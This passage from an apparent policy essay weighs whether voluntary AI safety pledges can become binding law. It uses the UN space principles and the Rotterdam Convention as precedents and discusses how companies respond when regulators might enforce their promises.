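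The speed came largely from agreement between the two space powers. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the main points of the declaration between themselves before the vote, and both said they would respect it. They also had few companies to protect. The comparable step for AI would be for Washington and Beijing to agree on a text first and then bring it to the Assembly. Their deal on incidents might be a start, but it covers much less than the 1963 principles did.

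The second example, the Rotterdam Convention, took longer. In 1989 the UN's food and environment agencies introduced a voluntary prior informed consent procedure for hazardous chemicals, which more than 150 countries eventually joined. Governments at the 1992 Rio summit asked for a binding version, formal negotiations began in 1996, and countries adopted the convention in 1998. It entered into force in 2004, fifteen years after the voluntary procedure began.

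Before negotiators drafted the Rotterdam Convention, officials following the voluntary procedure had already named national contact points, filled in forms and learned which chemicals caused problems, so the negotiators could write down a procedure that worked. Host states could test incident notices for AI in the same way, with a common form and a staffed contact point, before anyone signed a treaty. Fifteen years of voluntary practice would be far too long for AI, but two or three might be enough. The United States signed the Rotterdam Convention but never ratified it, which shows that a major producer can take part in the voluntary stage and still stay out of the binding one.

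Two successes also don't show how often non-binding texts become binding. At the same Rio summit, governments that could not agree on a forest treaty adopted non-binding principles instead, and more than thirty years later there is still no global forest treaty. A non-binding text seems most likely to become binding when the main powers already agree on its substance, or when officials have used it often enough to trust it.

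### Whether companies would stop making pledges

Companies may promise less if they expect governments to turn every promise into law. Voluntary pledges let companies try ideas that nobody is ready to make compulsory. Safety frameworks went from a voluntary practice to a legal requirement in California in two years. A company that saw this might keep its next good idea private.

Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice and Anthropic's separate document for California are some evidence that lawyers remove burdensome promises when a regulator might enforce them. The White House commitment also fits this theory, since it mostly covers procedures that a company can easily show it has followed and sets no limit that would force the company to stop. These choices could have other explanations, including competition.

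The evidence that companies stop pledging altogether is much weaker. All six companies at the White House signed a text that mentions codification, when California's law was already in force and New York's was months from taking effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft then signed the Paris Call, which commits them to comply with national safety standards. The threat of law can also produce more voluntary action, because a company may pledge in the hope of avoiding a law or shaping it. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions fell faster around 1990 in American states with more members of environmental groups, where companies had more reason to fear new rules.

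Some developers would also gain from rules that bind their rivals. Anthropic said it could not follow the strictest safeguards on its own, and Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for common standards.

Companies would be less deterred from making voluntary commitments if host states required the same minimum from all developers, including those that had never pledged anything, because staying silent would not exempt them. Governments could also let developers test additional safeguards and later drop them without penalty, provided they explained why and stayed above the minimum. Even then, a company would hesitate to promise to halt development, because that is the commitment it would least want a later law to make binding.
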